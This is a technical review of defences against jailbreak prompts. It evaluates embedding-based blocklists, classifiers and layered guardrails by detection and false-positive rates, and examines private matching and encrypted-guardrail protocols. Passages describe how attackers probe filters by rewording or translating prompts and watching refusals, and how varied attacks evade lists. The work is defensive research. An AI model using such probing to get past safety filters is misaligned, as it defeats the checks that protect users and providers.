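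The roles are sometimes similar. When Cloudflare's firewall checked a login with MIGP, the person logging in as Nadia could be a criminal with her leaked password. Pal and colleagues advise websites not to reveal the result to anyone who hasn't yet logged in. A chatbot provider is in a similar position when it checks a request from someone it has no reason to trust. But the website can withhold the result and make Nadia change her password later, while a chatbot can't easily hide the result because the user notices when he doesn't get an answer.

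### Where private matching has something to do

A private matching protocol lets two parties compare data without showing it to each other, so it is useful only if at least one of them still has data to keep secret from the other.

If the theatre replaced the filter on its ordinary chatbot with a perfect private protocol, it would still have to read each question to answer it, and the visitor would still learn whether the chatbot had blocked him. The protocol would add computation without hiding anything more from either side. It also would not stop probing, because the visitor could still send one question after another and watch which ones the chatbot refused.

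Providers can still limit how long they keep requests and which employees may read them. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic considered the retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

The same month, OpenAI announced a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for misuse across related requests, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. Images flagged as possible child abuse material are an exception. This gives customers more privacy, but it is not a private matching protocol because software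 still reads their requests.

A protocol is more useful when the list and the requests belong to different services. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) gives the example of a company whose business assistant and consumer chatbot operate under separate privacy rules. If the business assistant detects an attack, it can't pass the prompt to the chatbot, where the same attack may go unnoticed for months.

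Three Microsoft researchers propose that AI services share fingerprints, which are short codes computed from prompts, to find similar attacks without exchanging the text. They compare this to antivirus companies exchanging signatures of malicious files, and don't mention password checking. The fingerprints are meant to hide each service's prompts from the other services, but users would still see whether the chatbot refused their requests.

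The other useful case is a model whose provider can't read the requests. According to Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI has said that its long-term plans for ChatGPT include encryption that would hide messages even from the company, along with fully automated safety checks. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes Talaria, a system that runs the sensitive steps inside a protected virtual machine so that the cloud company running the model sees neither the prompts nor the responses. In the summary of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI acknowledges that how to combine this kind of privacy with safety checks is still an open question.

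HE-Guardrail is an attempt to do so with homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. The user encrypts a prompt, the server runs both the model and a guardrail on it, and only the user can decrypt the reply. The guardrail's verdict, g, should be 1 for a permitted request and 0 for a blocked one. But g is encrypted too, so the server can't look at it and decide what to send. Instead, it combines the model's answer, Y, with a standard refusal, R:

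reply = g × Y + (1 − g) × R

If g is 1, only the answer remains, and if g is 0, only the refusal does.

In practice, the computed value of g is slightly off. Suppose the model's vocabulary had only four words, and a blocked answer used the first while the refusal used the fourth. If g were 0.01 instead of 0, the user would decrypt (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99), and the 0.01 would reveal the blocked word. The server therefore adds random noise, which is strongest when g is near 0. The user might then get (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The largest number still corresponds to the refusal, but the blocked word no longer stands out.

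HE-Guardrail builds the verdict into the reply, so the user can't get the answer by ignoring a warning. This makes it better suited than MIGP's approach to users who may be adversaries. However, it assumes that the user's software follows the encryption protocol correctly, even if the prompt is malicious.

Min and colleagues tried this with three general-purpose guardrails, not with a blocklist. A blocklist could use the same final step, because both compare a score with a threshold. The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time, so encryption reduced accuracy very little.

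The guardrails were not very effective. The best one, Llama Guard, reduced the average success rate of attacks from 11.0% to 7.1% and wrongly rejected 1.8% of harmless prompts. Another, JBShield, didn't reduce the success rate at all. It also uses cosine similarity, but it compares the model's internal state with stored patterns rather than prompts with a list.

Hiding the verdict from the server also makes probing harder to notice. The user sees each refusal and can try another wording, while the server can count the user's requests but not the refusals.

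## Recognising a reworded prompt by its meaning

A filter that matches by meaning works only if rewordings of its entries score higher than harmless requests. In the theatre example, the only awkward case was a question about the history of magic. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, published in April 2026, tested the idea on real collections of harmful and harmless prompts in four languages.

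### From request to verdict

The filter in that study scores each request by its similarity to the nearest of 13,811 English entries and blocks the request if the score reaches the threshold. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, so comparing one request with the whole list takes about 14 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in milliseconds. The main embedding model, BGE-M3, gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so a Russian request can match an English entry without translation.

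The researchers chose the threshold by testing many values on held-out labelled prompts. They picked the value that caught the most harmful prompts while flagging no more than 1% of the harmless ones. The threshold was 0.79 for English prompts from the dataset that supplied the list. It was between 0.73 and 0.75 for translated prompts, presumably because translations score a little lower against English entries whether they are harmful or not.

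A single threshold for every language would be simpler for a provider, and the researchers propose 0.66, intended to keep false positives near 1%. It does so on one of their test sets. But on the dataset that supplied the blocklist, even the stricter threshold of 0.725 flagged 28% of harmless English prompts. The right threshold depends heavily on what the harmless requests look like, which a provider can't choose.

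### Four test sets and seven versions of each

The researchers used four public datasets, including the one that supplied the list. Safe-Guard consists largely of attacks that follow familiar templates. JailbreakBench has only 200 prompts but covers many kinds of harm. Aegis 2.0, from the chipmaker Nvidia, is the most varied and includes many unsafe requests that don't look like jailbreaks. The researchers translated each dataset into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with an open model called M2M100, and did not correct the translations.

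The first test measured how well the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate (the share of harmful prompts caught) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged). Plotting one against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

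In the theatre example, the four requests that ask for the secret score 1.00, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.92, and the two harmless ones score 0.94 and 0.28. Pairing each harmful request with each harmless one gives eight pairs. The harmful request scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. In the eighth, the Spanish rewording (0.92) scores below the history question (0.94).

The table gives the AUC for BGE-M3 on each dataset, followed by the detection rates of all three embedding models when they flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. Each range covers the English originals and the six translated versions.

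| Test set | AUC, BGE-M3 | Caught by BGE-M3 | Caught by E5 | Caught by Jina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset that supplied the list | 0.77–0.83 | 20.1–25.6% | 4.8–24.4% | 7.0–12.4% |
| Safe-Guard | 0.98–0.99 | 78.5–91.9% | 74.8–95.2% | 79.3–93.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.66–0.72 | 14.0–23.0% | 5.0–15.0% | 6.0–19.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.60–0.63 | 3.3–6.4% | 1.7–6.4% | 3.8–7.3% |

The paper also gives a second set of AUCs, in which the translated Safe-Guard prompts reach only 0.85 to 0.88. Those values are too low to be consistent with the detection rates the paper reports for the same prompts, so the table uses the higher AUCs.

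The filter catches most Safe-Guard attacks even after translation, but it misses about 19 out of 20 attacks on Aegis. The variety of attacks seems to be a much bigger problem than their language. A list of English jailbreaks can recognise a familiar attack translated into Arabic, but it can't recognise unfamiliar attacks even in English. On Aegis, BGE-M3 caught slightly fewer of the English originals than of any translated version.

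The AUC averages over thresholds that no provider would use, so models with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a practical threshold. On prompts from the blocklist's source dataset that M2M100 translated into Chinese, BGE-M3 has an AUC of 0.78 and E5 has 0.73. But at a false positive rate of 1%, BGE-M3 catches 21.6% of the harmful prompts and E5 only 4.8%.

Results would probably be worse in real use than in the table, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each dataset and language. In English, BGE-M3 needed a threshold of 0.68 to keep false positives at 1% on Safe-Guard and 0.81 on Aegis. A provider receives a mix of requests and doesn't know which threshold each one needs.

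Safe-Guard may also be easy to classify. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on all but one of a collection of prompt datasets, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The classifiers use a language model's internal activity instead of comparing prompts with a list. They sorted 96.7% of Safe-Guard's prompts correctly without training on any of them, compared with 97.9% after training on some. On a dataset from the same publisher as the codebook study's list, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that dataset was left out of training. High detection on Safe-Guard is therefore weak evidence that a filter would work elsewhere.

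### What a longer list changes

If a list misses too many harmful prompts, the obvious remedy is to add entries. To test whether length matters, the researchers cut the list to a quarter, a half and three quarters of its full length. These are the results for English prompts.

| Test set | Harmful caught, quarter list | Harmless flagged, quarter list | Harmful caught, full list | Harmless flagged, full list |
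|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset that supplied the list | 95% | 63% | 98% | 80% |
| Safe-Guard | 82% | 0.7% | 94% | 1.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 62% | 28% | 80% | 55% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 17% | 6% | 29% | 12% |

On all four datasets, the longer list caught more harmful prompts and flagged more harmless ones. The researchers don't state the threshold for this experiment, but the rates fit the single threshold they propose, 0.66. If they used it, it flagged between 1.8% and 80% of harmless prompts, depending on the dataset, although it was meant to flag about 1%.

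The experiment doesn't show whether a longer list is better once the threshold is raised to compensate, because the researchers didn't choose a new threshold for each length. The results on the English Safe-Guard prompts hint that it helps a little. Half the list caught 89.1% with a false positive rate of 1.2%, while the full list, at a stricter threshold, caught 91.9% with a false positive rate of 1.0%.

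For Safe-Guard prompts that M2M100 translated into Russian, the reported detection rate falls from 75% to 71% when the blocklist grows from three quarters of its length to full length. This is impossible at a fixed threshold, since the full list contains every entry in the shorter one. The researchers probably used a different threshold for some of the full-list results.

### The 96% fall in successful attacks

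The researchers also measured how many attacks got a harmful answer with and without the filter. They sent the prompts to Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are all small or old by 2026 standards. On the dataset that supplied the list, the filter cut successful attacks by an average of 96.2%.

This looks hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 20 to 26%. The paper doesn't give the threshold that produced the 96.2%, but its other figures show roughly how strict the filter was. Without the filter, 214 of the 500 harmful prompts that M2M100 translated into Russian succeeded against Qwen3-4B. With it, 5 succeeded, which the paper gives as 62.5% of the prompts that got through. So 8 got through, and the filter blocked the other 492, or 98%.

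At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter catches 22% of these Russian prompts. In the list-length experiment, catching 82% of them meant flagging 44% of the harmless prompts, and catching 98% almost certainly meant flagging more. According to the paper's abstract, the filter reduced attacks under strict limits on false positives, but this can't apply to the 96.2% figure. A filter that blocks half of all harmless requests would be useless to a chatbot provider.

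The Safe-Guard result is more informative. Successful attacks fell by 50% on average, and the same arithmetic gives blocking rates consistent with a false positive rate below 2%. On Aegis, successful attacks fell by 18.6%. The English figures for Aegis imply that the filter blocked about 30% of harmful prompts. In the list-length experiment, a filter that blocked that share also flagged 12% of harmless prompts.

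The Safe-Guard results also show that a filter's detection rate can overstate the protection it gives. The filter blocked about 72% of the prompts that M2M100 translated into Russian, but successful attacks on Qwen3-4B fell by only 53%, from 94 to 44. The prompts that got through succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 19% for the whole set. This is likely because the filter and the model's own safety training both recognise the most familiar attacks, so many of the prompts the filter blocked would have failed anyway.

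### A million requests

The test sets contain roughly as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, but a chatbot's traffic doesn't. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter performs about as well as BGE-M3 did on Aegis, catching 5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

The filter blocks 5 of the 100 harmful requests and 9,999 (1%) of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about one in 2,000 blocked requests is harmful.

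In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of blocked requests that really are harmful is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This share is called precision. The table compares the example with two better filters.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.05% |
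| 92% | 1% | 92 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 92% | 0.01% | 92 | 100 | 48% |

The second filter catches nearly all harmful requests, as BGE-M3 did on the English Safe-Guard prompts, but more than 99% of the requests it blocks are still harmless. Precision becomes respectable only when the false positive rate falls to about one in 10,000. The codebook study didn't test anything that strict, and its typical sample had only 500 harmless prompts, too few to measure such a rate.

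The figure of 100 harmful requests in a million is invented, but the problem remains when harmful requests are far more common. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to software that detects AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, nine out of ten alerts from one combination of detectors would be false. *Baszta* (2026), a paper about a safety classifier for Polish, cites precision figures of 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% for three other classifiers on real user traffic, a few percent of which was harmful.

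A false positive rate measured on one kind of text does not carry over to another. At the same threshold, Fomin's classifiers wrongly flagged 0.4% of a collection of everyday instructions but 17.4% of emails from Enron, the failed energy company. A provider would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

### Adding further checks to a list

A provider can use the list to select requests for a closer check instead of refusing them outright. In the first example above, a slower and more accurate check would examine only 10,004 requests out of a million. It could clear most of the harmless ones, but the 95 harmful requests that the list missed would never reach it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those but also flag more harmless requests. When BGE-M3 caught half the harmful English prompts in Aegis, it also flagged 29% of the harmless ones. At that rate, about 292,000 requests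 out of a million would need the slower check.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses these two stages without a list. A small classifier screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and stronger classifiers examine whatever it flags. The researchers judged false alarms partly by how often the system refused real requests in its first week of use, which avoids the problem of unrealistic test sets.

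*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also combines a list with further checks. The system stores about 2,400 jailbreak prompts and scores each request by its similarity to the three nearest, so one odd entry may matter less than it would in the codebook study. It refuses close matches immediately. A language model then checks whether each remaining request fits any of the attack strategies summarised from 30 research papers. If the request passes, the system compares the chatbot's answer with about 900 stored answers to successful jailbreaks.

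In tests with an older model, ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent's checks on the request alone caught 93.1% of attacks, and adding its check on the answer raised this to 93.9%. Meta's Llama Guard 4, a classifier, caught 72.0% when it checked both requests and answers. But GuardrailAgent also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. ChatGPT wrote these harmless prompts, and they were simple requests, so both rates could be quite different for real users.

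Many of the attacks in the test belonged to families already represented among the stored prompts. The system caught every attack in several families with fixed templates, and 70% to 91% of attacks in the two families with the most varied wording, depending on the family and the model under attack. Someone who deliberately avoids the stored prompts can get some requests past the comparison with them, although in Chang and colleagues' tests the later checks caught most of those requests.

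The extra checks are slow. Those on the request take 6.8 seconds on average and cost about $0.006, or $6,000 per million requests. Looking up an embedding in a list costs almost nothing by comparison, but alone it would not have produced these detection rates. For most families of attack, the strategy summaries were enough by themselves. The stored prompts mattered most for the two varied families.

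Some false positives came from poor entries in the blocklist. One harmless test prompt asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome that balanced history, art and local cuisine. GuardrailAgent matched it with a stored "jailbreak" that asked for a travel itinerary with a budget, packing advice and safety tips for solo travellers. That entry came from a public collection of jailbreak prompts, but nothing in the published excerpt looks harmful. GuardrailAgent builds its list automatically, so nobody had removed the entry.

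### Training a classifier on the same embeddings

A blocklist contains only harmful prompts, whereas a classifier is also trained on harmless ones and can therefore learn which features of an embedding separate the two. The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful. A request for a holiday itinerary may resemble an entry on the blocklist, but a classifier trained on plenty of harmless travel questions is more likely to let it through.

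Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, trained seven classifiers on the same embeddings of 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts, with 384 numbers per prompt. The best, which combines many small decision trees, caught 95.9% of harmful test prompts and had an AUC of 0.990. Logistic regression caught 94.7%. The method most like a blocklist finds the five training prompts nearest to a new prompt, harmful or harmless, and uses their labels to classify the new one. It caught 86.0%, the lowest of the seven, although a slightly higher share of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

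Fomin found a similar gap using a model's internal activity instead of embeddings. Across datasets left out of training, logistic regression classified 81.8% of prompts correctly, compared with 76.0% for a simpler method that measures how close each prompt is to the average harmful and average harmless example. Neither comparison involves a list exactly like the codebook study's, but both suggest that, with the same information, learning weights works better than measuring closeness alone.

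Ahmed and colleagues' figures for false positives are harder to trust. They report that logistic regression flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. They report a precision of 95.2% for their best classifier, which means that about one in 20 of the prompts it flagged was harmless. But they also write that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, and the threshold was 0.25, so no harmless prompt would have been flagged. Those two results can't both describe the same test. Ahmed and colleagues did not test paraphrased or translated attacks, and at the usual threshold their best classifier missed all 60 prompts from one family of attacks.

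Classifiers have the same weakness as lists, but in a milder form. In Fomin's tests, the AUC was 0.996 on datasets that had contributed to the training data and 0.912 on datasets left out of it. The lower figure is still far better than the 0.60 to 0.63 that the codebook study reported on Aegis, although the test sets differ too much for a direct comparison. Fomin also tested classifiers already in wide use. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, and it flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2, also from Meta, flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts but caught fewer than half of the plainly harmful requests and fewer than half of the jailbreaks.

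Jaiswal and colleagues compared an embedding list with other defences on six small open models, testing each combination of model and defence with 74 attack prompts. With the embedding list, roughly 25 to 30% of attacks on the more vulnerable models still succeeded. Keyword filtering did worse, with up to 42% of attacks succeeding. The best defence was a second language model that checked each answer before the user saw it, which cut the success rate to between zero and about 10%. Because it checks the answer, it can detect harm however the user worded the request, but it requires an extra language model run for every answer.

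Using a list instead of a small classifier saves little time, because both need the prompt's embedding. In Ahmed and colleagues' fastest version, computing the embedding took 35 milliseconds and classifying it took 2.

Because lists are quick to update, they have an advantage when an attack is new. Chang and colleagues started one version of their system with an empty list and added a prompt whenever the check on the answer caught an attack that the checks on the request had missed. After about 90 harmful prompts, the request checks' detection rate had risen from 3% to 80%. Detection improved fastest for attacks built on fixed templates, where one stored example can catch many copies.

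## Protocols that test for a near match without showing either side's data

The filters tested above all read the request and the list unencrypted. They can't be used when one organisation holds the list, another holds the requests, and neither may show its data to the other. Cryptographic protocols can compare the two without revealing either side's data. They are fast enough for everyday use when looking for exact matches, but finding near matches between long embeddings is still very hard.

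### What the protocols promise

Suppose an AI provider and a user both trust the same third party. The provider gives the third party its blocklist, and the user submits a request. The third party tells the user only whether the request matches, then discards the data. A private matching protocol replaces the third party with messages between the provider and the user. It is secure if neither side learns more from the messages than it would have learned from the third party.

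Even the stranger reveals something about the list, because if she says "match", the visitor learns that his question resembles an entry. Answer leakage is what correct answers reveal about the list, however well the protocol is built. Protocol leakage is anything the messages or software reveal beyond the answer. Cryptography can make protocol leakage very small, but it can't reduce answer leakage, because the visitor is supposed to get the answer. Pal and colleagues accept this limit in MIGP, where attackers may still use the secure similarity test to extract leaked passwords.

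Designers allow some leaks on purpose. For instance, MIGP uses a bucket number that reveals a little about the username because this makes the protocol faster. A less obvious leak occurs if the service adds newly breached passwords to a bucket without changing its secret key, because someone who saved the old bucket can tell which codes are new. Pal and colleagues don't know how an attacker would exploit this, but they prefer to change the key as a precaution.

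Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* that a protocol published in 2025 leaked information about one party's data because of a design mistake. It reused a random value where it needed fresh ones.

### Curious parties and dishonest ones

A security claim also depends on how the parties are assumed to behave. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages. Protocols that withstand malicious parties are harder to build and usually slower. Most research on private near matching assumes that all parties are honest but curious, according to Blass and Noubir's *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption*.

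That assumption fits a company with a reputation to lose better than it fits an anonymous user. Pal and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious service but allow for malicious users.

Even a protocol that withstands malicious parties can't control what they put into it. A dishonest service can load the wrong list, and a prober can submit any guess he likes, get a correct answer, and try again, all without breaking the protocol's rules.

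### Listing variants and testing for equality

One approach is to test for near matches using exact matching, as MIGP does with its stored variants. SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a hidden list, does the same with DNA sequences. Customers' orders may be trade secrets and the list is sensitive, so neither side should see the other's data.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the people who maintain the list generate variants of its entries in advance, and the database stores only a keyed code for each one. When an order arrives, the manufacturer's software cuts it into short pieces of fixed length and gets a code for each piece through an OPRF, as in MIGP, but with separate key servers. The software then sends the codes to the database, which checks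 for exact matches.

MIGP's service holds both the leaked passwords and the key. SecureDNA keeps its list and key on separate servers. The database server stores codes but not the key, and the key servers hold the key but receive only blinded values. By design, nobody needs to hold the complete list in readable form.

If everyone is honest but curious, the key servers learn nothing about the order or the list. The manufacturer learns whether the order matches. The database server learns how long the order is and possibly whether it shares pieces with other customers' orders. If there is a match, the server also learns which codes matched, but not what they stand for.

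A dishonest key server would be much worse, because anyone with the key could compute codes for every possible piece and so read both the orders and the list. SecureDNA therefore splits the key into shares held by different servers. In one example, any three of five servers can do the calculation together, but the shares from only two reveal nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements.

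A key server could also sabotage the check by returning wrong values. *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, a second paper by Baum, Berlips and colleagues, adds a test for this. The small group from the MIGP example can illustrate the test, with 5 as the key and only remainders after dividing by 23 counting. Suppose the software wants the fifth power of 4 and already knows from the setup that the fifth power of 2 is 9.

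1. It adds a second query, 12, because 4 × 12 = 48, which leaves 2.
2. It blinds both queries, so the servers can't tell which is the real one.
3. After unblinding, the answers should be 12 and 18. Their product is 216, which leaves 9, as it should.

If a server altered an answer, the product would almost certainly not be 9. One extra query can test a whole batch, so the check added less than 5% to the computation in every case the researchers tried. SecureDNA uses this check in practice.

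The manufacturer's software handles about 1,100 letters of DNA per second on each processor core, and a typical check takes less time than most web pages take to load. A provider of AI models could use the same design to check requests against another organisation's list of exact prompts and predictable edits. Like a DNA manufacturer, the provider would want the check to work, but the check would find only the variants on the list.

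### Computing a distance on hidden numbers

To catch free rewordings, the two sides have to compare embeddings, which means multiplying numbers that they can't show each other. They can do this with secret sharing, which splits a number into random parts that add up to it but reveal nothing separately.

In tenths, the visitor's embedding in the earlier theatre example is (6, 8) and the theatre's entry is (8, 6). To prepare for multiplying the visitor's 6 by the theatre's 8, the visitor's computer receives a random number, 4, and the theatre's receives another, 3. The computers also receive random shares that add up to the product of these random numbers, 12, with 5 going to the visitor and 7 to the theatre.

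1. The visitor's computer sends 6 − 4 = 2, and the theatre's sends 8 − 3 = 5.
2. The visitor's computer multiplies its 4 by the 5 it received and adds its share, 5, which makes 25.
3. The theatre's computer multiplies its 8 by the 2 it received and adds its share, 7, which makes 23.

The results add up to 48, which is 6 × 8, although neither computer knows the total. In a real system both would keep only remainders, as in the OPRF, so the 2 and the 5 they exchange could hide any number. They multiply 8 by 6 in the same way, and each adds up its own results, which gives them shares of 96. They must then check whether the hidden total reaches the threshold without revealing it. This comparison usually takes more work than a multiplication.

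Pal and colleagues based their estimate of 16 seconds for a bucket of 10,000 passwords on a test of this method with CrypTen, a software library for secret sharing. Each embedding had 100 numbers. Network delays would add to the time because the method needs several rounds of messages. The researchers left open whether a better protocol could be fast enough.

Checking prompts would take longer. The codebook study's list has 13,811 entries of 1,024 numbers each, which would require 14 times as many multiplications but only 1.4 times as many threshold comparisons. With the same software, the 16 seconds would become anything from 22 seconds to nearly four minutes, depending on which operation takes most of the time. The software dates from around 2021, so a newer system would presumably be faster, but a chatbot user won't wait even 22 seconds for a filter.

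### Narrowing the list to a bucket

An approach that needs less computation first picks out the entries that could plausibly match, then runs the computationally heavy test only on those. Researchers developed it for images, where the usual similarity hash is a string of 256 binary digits. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of digits in which they differ.

*Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) presents protocols of this kind for encrypted messaging. The service divides its list of hashes into buckets. The user's software works out which bucket its image belongs to and fetches that bucket by private information retrieval, which hides the choice from the service. The two sides then test privately whether any hash in the bucket is close enough to the image's hash to count as a match.

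Hua and colleagues report that a query against about a million images took 27.5 seconds, excluding network delays and a one-time set-up of 37.2 seconds. The protocol missed almost 17% of slightly altered images, presumably because a small change can move an image into a different bucket.

Hua and colleagues' own design, introduced earlier, is faster because it lets the service see a little of the image's hash. Suppose the user's software reads the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 from four positions in the hash. It flips one at random and sends 1, 0, 0, 1 with the positions. If the service fills the bucket with every entry that differs from these digits in at most one position, about five in sixteen unrelated entries will get in by chance. Sending more digits makes the bucket smaller but reveals more of the hash. Flipping more digits protects the user better but makes the service more likely to leave out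 the right entry. The researchers compromised between these aims with buckets that held 9.3% of the list.

| | Kulshrestha and Mayer | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| List size | About 1 million images | About 8.4 million images |
| Time per query | 27.5 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds in the fastest version |
| Similar images missed | Almost 17% | Up to 5% |
| Who learns the result | The service | The user |
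| What the service learns about the image otherwise | Not even its bucket | A few altered digits of its hash |
| What the user learns about the list | Nothing, if the service chooses to protect it | The hashes in one bucket, in the fastest version |

Kulshrestha and Mayer's approximate protocol tells the service, but not the user, whether the user's image is close to a listed one, according to slides from a talk at the IETF, the body that sets technical standards for the internet. This protects the list well, but users lose their protection if an image matches, even by mistake. Hua and colleagues' design instead keeps the result from the service, so it mainly protects the user.

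In Hua and colleagues' fastest version, the user's software downloads the hashes in the bucket. This is at least 29 times faster than the same check without buckets, but someone who made enough queries could collect much of the list. To protect the list as well, the two sides can run a secret-sharing protocol on the bucket. With CrypTen, buckets made this protocol 67 times faster, and in many cases it couldn't process the full list.

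Apple proposed a third arrangement for images. Its hash is meant to give similar images the same code, so an exact-match protocol is enough. Apple would have learned about a user's matching images only after the number of matches passed a threshold, so one false positive would not have exposed anyone.

If text behaved like images, a bucket would contain about 1,300 of the codebook study's 13,811 entries, and the secret-sharing test would take 2 to 21 seconds. But Hua and colleagues warn that their results depend on the images they used. They also studied what the service learns from a single query, not from a long conversation.

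### Comparing whole sets with fuzzy PSI

Fuzzy private set intersection (fuzzy PSI) is the general form of the problem. A sender and a receiver each hold a set of items. The receiver learns which of the sender's items lie within a fixed distance, δ, of one of its own, and neither side learns anything else.

This reveals too much to a blocklist's users. If the theatre is the sender and the visitor the receiver, the visitor receives the embedding of any entry that nearly matches their question. If they swap roles, the theatre receives the embedding of the visitor's question. A blocklist would need a version that outputs only whether there is a near match. This should be feasible, because many of these protocols already contain a test that can give a yes-or-no answer for a single pair of items.

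Comparing every pair of items is too slow for large sets. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which has two phases. A coarse phase gives each item a label so that any two items within distance δ share one. An exact phase then tests only the pairs with the same label.

One way to assign labels is to divide the space into a grid and use each cell as a label. On a flat map, a square that reaches δ in each direction from a point can touch four cells if each cell is 2δ wide. With eight numbers per item instead of two, it can touch 2⁸ = 256 cells. With 1,024 numbers, the number of cells has 309 digits, so grids are useless for text embeddings.

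Measuring distance now takes much less work. To check whether one whole number is within δ of another, several protocols list every number in the range, which is variant generation for numbers. Newer ones list binary prefixes instead. In four binary digits, the numbers from 8 to 15 all start with 1, so one prefix replaces eight numbers. For a δ of 1,024, a dozen prefixes can replace 2,049 numbers.

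Prefixes and lighter cryptography have quickly made these protocols faster. Yang and colleagues' protocols run 12 to 145 times faster than one that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, and 9 to 80 times faster than a 2025 protocol by Dang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report running up to 43.7 times faster than earlier work and sending up to 31.3 times less data. In *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (November 2026), Hao, Yang and colleagues reported speeds up to 145 times those of another protocol from 2025. The table shows some of their results for a δ of 1,024 when both sides' sets are the same size.

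| Items on each side | Numbers per item | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2 | 1 second | 4 MB |
| 262,144 | 2 | 20 seconds | 122 MB |
| 262,144 | 8 | 385 seconds | 6.5 GB |
| 4,096 | 64 | 3 seconds | 205 MB |
| 262,144 | 64 | 245 seconds | 13.1 GB |

Both sides ran on one powerful server with a simulated 10-gigabit connection. On an ordinary 100-megabit connection, sending 13.1 GB would take about 17 minutes.

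Text embeddings commonly have 768 or 1,024 numbers, 12 or 16 times as many as the longest items in these tests. In the protocol for 64 numbers, doubling the length of the items roughly doubles the time and the data. If that continued, comparing two sets of 4,096 embeddings with 1,024 numbers each would take about 48 seconds and 3.3 GB. That would be too slow for a chatbot. Two companies comparing their lists overnight could wait that long, but the protocol wouldn't work on those lists.

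### Entries that lie too close together

The protocol for 64 numbers is faster than the one for eight because it avoids the grid, but it requires the items in each set to be far apart. Most fast protocols have some requirement of this kind. Roughly, any two entries must be more than 2δ apart, so that no point is within δ of both.

For embeddings of length 1, a similarity of s corresponds to a straight-line distance of √(2 − 2s), so a threshold of 0.90 gives a δ of about 0.45. Two entries are more than 2δ apart only if their similarity is below 0.60. The theatre therefore couldn't list both "How does the magician saw a woman in half?" and the version with "lady", which have a similarity of 0.99. At 0.79, the codebook study's threshold for English prompts from its own dataset, any two entries would need a similarity below 0.16.

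A blocklist is likely to break this rule, because listing several rewordings of one request helps catch more of them. The theatre could keep only one entry from each cluster, but it would then miss requests that resemble only the removed entries.

The actual assumptions are often stricter. For long items, Zhang and colleagues assume that each entry differs from all the others by more than 2δ in at least one of its numbers. Sets of random items almost always meet this condition, but sets of rewordings don't, because their embeddings are close in every number.

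Hao and colleagues' protocol for long items requires entries to differ from each other by more than 2δ in every number, which they admit is "not entirely realistic". Embeddings of length 1 can't meet this requirement. At a threshold of 0.79, two entries would have to differ by about 1.3 in all 1,024 numbers, but two embeddings of length 1 can differ by that much in at most two.

In *Fuzzy Private Set Intersection for Real-World Datasets*, Singh, Jia and Kate (2026) found that real data doesn't meet the usual assumptions. They propose a weaker assumption, that the items are not too densely packed, and a way to convert existing protocols to use it. One of their examples is password matching.

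*Fuzzy Private Set Intersection under Density-Bounded Assumptions* (Paik and Seo, 2026) allows entries to lie close together as long as no entry has too many neighbours in any single number. This would probably not help with text embeddings. In an embedding of 1,024 numbers scaled to length 1, a typical number is only about 0.03 in size, so with a δ of 0.65 nearly every entry would be a neighbour of nearly every other.

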